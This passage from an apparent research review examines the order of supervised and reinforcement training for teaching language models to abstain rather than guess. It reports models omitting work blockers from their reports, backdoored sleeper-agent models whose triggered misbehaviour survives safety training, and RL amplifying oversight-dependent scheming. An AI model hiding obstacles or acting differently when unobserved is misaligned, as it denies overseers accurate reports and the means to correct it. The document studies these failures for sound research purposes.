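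Most of these results fit TruthRL's finding that the score for abstaining largely determines whether RL encourages it. The harder questions in *When Silence Is Golden* may be an exception, and they illustrate that a reward for abstaining has little effect if the model seldom abstains at the right time during training. None of the abstention rewards addresses Atmakuru and Goyal's problem, because a correct final answer can still come with false reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that checking the reasoning too could lower accuracy on long answers, so it is not an easy fix.

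### Honesty reports on deployed models

Companies now publish some honesty results for the models they release. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they failed more often than their predecessor to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this kind of failure in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

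If a model notices that a file is missing and doesn't mention it in its report, that is an honesty failure. RL could be the cause, because a grader may prefer a report that looks finished. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thought the model seemed "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". That is a commentator's impression from using the finished model and reading other users' reactions, neither of which shows how the model learned the behaviour.

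SFT could produce the same omission. If the example reports came from sessions in which every file was present, the model would learn to write reports that mention no obstacles. A reward that checks the finished work but not the report could also produce it. In a long task, the model could also omit an early error message because it lost track of it. A test that counts unmentioned obstacles would not distinguish between these causes.

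OpenAI compared finished models, which may differ in their pretraining, SFT data, RL tasks and graders at once. It also found that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models can often report an obstacle when told to. But either SFT or RL could have taught them not to do so by default.

To find the cause, a developer would need to run the same tests after each stage of training, then repeat the suspected stage with only its data or its reward changed. The tests alone might not identify the cause. If omissions rose during RL, the reward might have caused them, or RL might have strengthened a habit that SFT had taught, since RL can only reinforce reports that the model already writes.

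## In what order to run supervised and reinforcement stages

RL can reward a model for saying "I don't know" only if the model sometimes says it. If the model abstains on a question with probability $q$, a group of $n$ sampled answers contains at least one abstention with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Chance that one answer is an abstention | Groups with at least one abstention | Groups with nothing but abstentions |
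|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 43% |

Suppose every guess at the question is wrong. Under TruthRL's rewards (0 for an abstention, −1 for an error), a single abstention among seven errors gets an advantage of +2.65, which strongly reinforces abstaining. But if the probability of abstaining, $q$, is 0.001, about 124 groups in 125 contain only errors and give the model nothing to learn from. The developer could sample more answers, but would need about 410 per question for a 34% chance of at least one abstention. If a short round of SFT first raised $q$ to 0.05, eight samples would give the same chance.

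This is a reason to do some SFT first. SFT can add behaviour that a model wouldn't reliably produce by itself, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a typical use of it. But training on unknown examples does damage, which is a reason to keep the stage small and its answers within the model's knowledge. The stage can also teach too much abstention. At $q = 0.9$, nearly half the groups again provide no signal.

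Llama did not need a stage to introduce abstention in the TruthRL experiments because it already abstained on some questions. But SFT on reference answers and RL with a right-or-wrong reward both eliminated abstention, so a developer who ran either first would probably have to reintroduce it before rewarding it.

### What RL can do with a rare behaviour

RL can amplify a rare behaviour quickly. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues studied this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) by training a small transformer to decide whether a list of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A quarter of the training examples worked through the bits one at a time, and the rest gave only the answer. The model learned to work through the bits but not to answer correctly without doing so. When it always chose its most likely next token, it gave only the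 answer and was right half the time, even after millions of examples. RL raised its accuracy to 100% almost immediately.

The long answers were always right and the short ones were right half the time. If training keeps only correct answers, the odds of a long answer double in each round. Reaching even odds takes fewer than two doublings if one answer in four is long at the start, and about ten if one in a thousand is. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a result of this form for a simplified model, provided the long answers aren't exponentially rare. In their experiments, RL sometimes failed if it began before the model had learned the long method well.

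A developer who looks only at a model's most likely answer could miss occasional abstentions that RL could reinforce. It therefore makes sense to sample many answers and count the abstentions before adding SFT to teach abstention.

The model also has to learn when to abstain. In *Select and Improve* (2026), Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman gave Qwen2.5 1.5B puzzles in an invented number system. Some asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. They used SFT to teach one version of the model only the forward method, another only the backward method, and a third both, with the method chosen at random for each puzzle. All three then got about 80% of puzzles right.

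After RL on harder puzzles, the forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. The mixed model reached at least 95%, mainly because it learned which method suited which puzzle. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge during RL. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) likewise finds, in a simplified theoretical model, that SFT generalises to methods its data cover well, while RL generalises more widely.

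If answering and abstaining are like the two methods, SFT might only need to supply examples of both, and RL could teach the model when to use each. The analogy is optimistic because a puzzle's wording reveals its type, while nothing in a question about Kalai's birthday shows whether the model has learned the date. The model has to rely on its own internal signals for that.

### How much supervised training to do first

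The case for a very small first stage comes from Misra, Vinod and Dai's *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026). They took an SFT dataset of about 6,900 worked solutions to school maths problems and deliberately inserted six kinds of error, such as multiplying instead of dividing. They varied the type, position and share of errors to make 361 versions of the dataset. They then trained copies of OLMo 2 1B on these versions and ran GRPO on each copy with the original, correct answers.

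After SFT on clean data, the model solved 43.6% of test problems, given two attempts at each. After SFT on data in which every example was corrupted, it solved 13.8% on average. Adding GRPO brought it to about 60% in both cases. With GRPO alone, it solved 35.0%, but with GRPO after SFT on eight three-line sums, all of them wrong, it solved 69.3%.

Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches the form of an answer and RL teaches the reasoning. Part of SFT's benefit may come simply from teaching the model to write a particular marker before its answer, because the grader gave no reward without it, however good the reasoning. The lead over clean data also needs caution, since SFT on eight correct sums led to a score of only 60.9%, which suggests that scores vary a good deal between runs. With 32 attempts per problem, GRPO alone solved 80.1%, less than 10 points behind the other versions.

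Still, RL can evidently remove a bad habit learned during SFT. The reward mattered because corrupted reasoning usually led to a wrong answer, which earned nothing. Making up a birthday likewise loses reward if abstaining scores higher than a wrong answer.

Other experiments favour a much larger first stage. Ding, Chen and colleagues trained on up to 889,000 worked solutions for *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). These are their results for Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over six maths benchmarks:

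| SFT data | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 (untrained) | 3.0 |
| 1,000 solutions | 24.2 | 25.0 |
| 102,000 harder solutions | 55.6 | 56.4 |
| 889,000 solutions | 67.7 | 70.4 |

The untrained model was almost never right, so RL had little to reinforce. With the larger Qwen2.5 7B, SFT on the full dataset followed by RL reached 78.1. Ding and colleagues estimated that RL alone would level off at 74.3 and a leading joint method at 72.7. They advise starting RL when the loss on held-out demonstrations stops falling. In runs with a stronger RL algorithm, switching after a tenth of that much SFT lowered the estimated ceiling from 84.0 to 80.7. Continuing SFT on easy problems far beyond the recommended point made the later gains from RL collapse.

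The model that scores best after SFT isn't always the best one to take into RL. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters for *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025). In one set of runs, the maths score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Repeating the same SFT data raised Qwen3's score after SFT but lowered it after RL. A better predictor of the score after RL was whether at least one of many sampled answers was correct, which RL needs to make progress.

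They also found that short solutions, which resembled the model's own writing, raised its score fastest during SFT but led to worse results after RL than solutions of mixed length. This complicates the advice to keep SFT close to what the model already does. On visual puzzles, *Jigsaw-R1* (2025) found that doing any SFT first could reduce the benefit of RL.

These results conflict less if we separate skills from facts. A worked solution can teach a method that applies to new problems, so it can be useful even if the model couldn't have written it. Learning one stranger's birthday doesn't help with anyone else's. A developer could therefore use a large SFT stage for mathematics while limiting its factual examples to questions the model can already answer correctly. This is an inference, because the experiments measured correct answers in maths and puzzles and did not count guesses or abstentions.

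### When supervised training comes last

Reversing the order clearly hurt performance in the main direct comparison. In *SRFT* (2025), Fu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in both orders and averaged its scores on five maths benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| SFT | 47.3 |
| RL | 49.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 52.5 |
| RL, then SFT | 37.4 |
| RL, then SFT with a KL penalty | 38.3 |

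SFT raised the untrained model's score by 13 points but lowered the RL-trained model's by 12. Fu and colleagues connect this to entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are. After RL, the model was nearly certain of most tokens. SFT then trained it toward different tokens, and entropy jumped while performance dropped. Entropy levelled off after about 90 steps, which they take as a sign that RL had left the model less able to learn from demonstrations.

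Yuan, Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025). In their measurements, SFT changed the parameters much more than RL in every layer, so they suspect that SFT overwrites what the model learned from RL. This is consistent with *RL's Razor*, in which RL stayed closer to the starting model. RL's smaller changes also seem more fragile. When Yuan, Chen and colleagues randomly undid half the parameter changes after training, the SFT model's score fell by 0.9 points and the RL model's by 5.6.

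Both explanations could be right, and neither experiment distinguishes between them. The KL penalty in *SRFT* should have limited how far the outputs moved, but it recovered less than a point. Either the penalty was too weak or large changes to the outputs are only part of the problem.

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, argue that each stage must undo some of the other's work, whichever comes first. For SFT followed by RL, they assume that the SFT model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ matches its training data perfectly. If RL then produces $\pi_{\text{RL}}$, the SFT loss rises by an amount that works out as

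$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{SFT}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{RL}})\big]$$

This is never negative, and it is zero only if RL changes nothing. The result is correct but unsurprising, because any move away from a perfect fit makes the fit worse.

A higher SFT loss can be a sign that a model has become more honest. In the earlier example with 100 training questions, the honest model had a much higher loss on the annotators' answers than the guessing model, so any training that stopped the guessing would have to raise that loss.

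For RL followed by SFT, Niu and colleagues assume that RL has found a policy from which the reward drops in every direction. Any change SFT makes to the model must then lower the reward. This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption, and a real RL run may stop well short of such a point.

They tested both orders on Qwen3-0.6B, which had to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. When RL followed SFT, the SFT loss rose abruptly as RL began and ended higher than the untrained model's. When SFT followed RL, accuracy fell sharply once SFT began and ended at about 67%, compared with 69% before any training. These findings are consistent with the maths results, but one small model on one task can't establish a general law.

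The order matters for honesty because companies often fine-tune a finished model for a new purpose. This can accidentally damage the model's honesty, as SFT on HotpotQA did in Llama 3.1 8B. If developers must run SFT after honesty training, they should include appropriate abstentions in the new data and rerun the honesty tests.

### Alternating the stages or combining them

Some methods alternate between SFT and RL. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes ReLIFT, which runs RL until it has collected enough questions that the model can't solve, then trains on expert solutions to those questions and returns to RL. Yuan and colleagues' method, MIFO, also alternates, but during SFT it freezes the parameters that RL changed most and computes the loss only on the tokens the model is least certain about. Yuan and colleagues report better reasoning scores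 than the previous best method, using 1.5% of that method's SFT data and 20.4% of its RL data.

On factual questions, the same design could teach a model to guess. The questions it keeps getting wrong are mostly ones whose answers it doesn't know, and its least certain tokens would often be the missing names and dates. MIFO would therefore concentrate SFT on the unknown facts that teach the model to guess. A version for honesty would have to use "I don't know" as the target for such questions, unless the developer wanted to teach the fact.

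The simplest joint method adds the SFT and RL losses. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the alternatives. Their method, BRIDGE, trains the model on both losses while a small add-on module learns to favour supervised updates that increase the reward beyond what RL achieves alone. The table gives average scores on five maths benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
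|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 20.7 | 26.6 |
| SFT | 27.9 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| RL | 32.2 | 21.8 | 42.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 32.2 | 18.9 | 45.5 |
| SFT and RL losses added | 29.4 | 20.0 | 40.1 |
| BRIDGE | 36.0 | 24.7 | 49.9 |

Adding the SFT and RL losses together made reward grow most slowly during training, and final accuracy was between that of SFT and RL for all three models. SFT followed by RL helped the largest model, made no difference to Qwen2.5 3B and hurt Llama, so the usual order isn't reliably better than RL alone.

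Research groups also disagree about more sophisticated joint methods. Fu and colleagues reported a score of 59.1 for theirs, compared with 52.5 for SFT followed by RL. When Chen and colleagues ran the same method, it did worse than SFT followed by RL on two of the three models. Ding and colleagues found the method unstable and argue that joint methods look good mainly in comparisons that use small SFT datasets.

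BRIDGE did tolerate wrong rewards better than RL, which could matter for honesty, where graders make mistakes. When Chen and colleagues randomly reversed 20% of the rewards, RL's average on Qwen2.5 3B fell from 32.2 to 13.9, slightly below the untrained model. BRIDGE's average fell only from 36.0 to 32.9, because its supervised examples were unaffected. But supervised examples full of facts the model doesn't know would just as steadily train it to guess.

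### What later RL can restore

If SFT has already done damage, a later RL stage may repair some of it. Jin, Luan and colleagues measured this in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) by saving the model at many points during SFT and starting RL from each one. In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a second test, which made that test out-of-distribution (OOD), or unlike the training data.

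Llama 3.2 11B's accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in SFT and then fell, while its accuracy under the original rule kept improving. RL recovered part of the loss, but only when it started from checkpoints midway through SFT, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the original problems. Outside that range, too many attempts earned the same reward. RL generally didn't beat the early peak, so stopping SFT sooner would have worked about as well.

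Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained two Qwen2.5 models on general reasoning with SFT and then on maths with RL. One of their tests was TruthfulQA, the closest thing to an honesty measure in these comparisons.

| Model and test | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, TruthfulQA | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| 7B, average of six tests | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
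| 3B, TruthfulQA | 59.9 | 49.4 | 52.9 |
| 3B, average of six tests | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 |

On TruthfulQA, RL restored about three quarters of the loss in the larger model and a third in the smaller one, even though it rewarded only maths answers. The true losses may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers picked the best point in hindsight. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, not whether it abstains when it should.

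Recovery was weaker in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Qwen2.5 3B averaged 32.6 on code and science questions before training and 21.2 after SFT on maths. Adding RL raised the average only to 24.8, whereas a model trained with RL alone scored 35.4.

The sampling calculation suggests that RL could bring back a fact only if the model still sometimes produces it. Suppose fine-tuning has led a model to place Milan in Greece, but it still answers "Italy" in 5% of its samples. A group of eight samples then contains at least one right answer 34% of the time, and RL can reinforce it. If "Italy" never appears, RL can at best teach the model to say that it doesn't know.

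### Habits that don't appear in the samples

Later training is least likely to correct a habit that shows up only under special conditions. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. This deceptive behaviour could survive safety training with SFT, RL from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which made the behaviour harder to find.

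On-policy training can miss dishonest behaviour that depends on a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million and RL uses 100,000 prompts, training has only about a 10% chance of encountering it. Without the trigger, the model answers honestly and receives full reward, so training doesn't correct the hidden behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately implanted the deception, and ordinary SFT may not produce anything so selective. Later work has studied less artificial cases. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) finds that RL can amplify behaviour that depends on whether the model is under oversight. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), agents with an incentive to deceive did so 51% of the time. The only intervention that clearly changed this rate was SFT aimed at honesty combined with a reward based on outcomes,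 which lowered it to 40%.

A general guessing habit should be easier to correct, because it appears in answers to many kinds of questions. TruthRL trained on a single set of questions, and abstention carried over to three other sets. But a model could have learned to guess only in a narrow area, such as local history or rare diseases. If the RL questions come mostly from popular trivia, training may not correct that habit, and a test built from similar questions may not detect it.

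### Published training recipes

Most published recipes begin with SFT but differ in what follows. According to Niu and colleagues, DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with RL alone, then built R1 by alternating SFT and RL twice. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade starts with several stages of SFT and then applies RL to one subject area at a time. Kang and colleagues describe a common three-stage version, in which preference tuning (DPO) comes between SFT and RL. They also quote developers who disagree about SFT. In its R1 report, DeepSeek calls an initial SFT stage necessary, while Meta warns in its account of Llama 4 that too much SFT can restrict later RL.

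R1's second SFT stage came after RL, the order that did so badly in *SRFT*. How well that order works probably depends on the SFT data. Demonstrations from another model can change a trained policy a lot, while answers sampled from the RL model itself would change it much less.

Kang and colleagues note that companies often assign SFT and RL to separate teams, each with its own targets. The SFT team might then choose a model because it answers more questions correctly, without checking whether it still abstains. If it doesn't, the RL team will have no abstentions to reward.

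The same order can also have opposite effects on honesty. Training after SFT made InstructGPT invent more information but raised the share of supported claims in OLMo 3 7B's biographies. The rewards and the SFT data matter too.

### Options for honesty training

SFT followed by RL with an abstention reward has the most direct support, as long as the model still abstains often enough after SFT for RL to reinforce it. If there is also a risk that easy bluffing will displace honest attempts, a developer can reward honest attempts generously at first and reduce that reward later.

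On-policy distillation could serve as a middle stage. If the loss penalises the student for giving low probability to the teacher's likely tokens, training could make "I don't know" more likely even if the student never sampled it, which RL can't do. But the teacher would have to abstain when the student lacks the fact, and a stronger model would give the answer instead. A better teacher might be a copy of the student whose prompt includes a record of its right and wrong attempts. This is still a proposal, since the distillation experiments described earlier mostly measured maths, coding and new skills.

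A developer can avoid RL by rewriting the supervised data to fit the model's own answers. This can teach the model to abstain starting with the first training example, but the developer has to check those answers for made-up claims.

These strengths and weaknesses suggest an order:

1. Teach new skills, and any facts the model really needs, with SFT.
2. Sample the resulting model to find out which questions it can answer.
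3. Run a short SFT stage in which it answers those questions and abstains on some of the others.
4. Run RL on a wide range of questions, with a higher reward for abstaining than for an error.
5. Repeat the honesty tests after any further training, especially SFT.

Teaching facts comes first because it changes what the model knows, which would make labels collected earlier wrong. The short stage comes just before RL so that the model abstains often enough for RL to reinforce it. This order is inferred from separate experiments, most of them on mathematics. A fair test would compare different orders of the same steps on one model.

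Such a test should also include a version that stops after step 3. For OLMo 3 7B, SFT on matched data alone came close to the fully trained official model on biographies and beat it on WildHalu. If this result held with the same data and base model, a developer who mainly wanted fewer unsupported claims might not need the RL stage.
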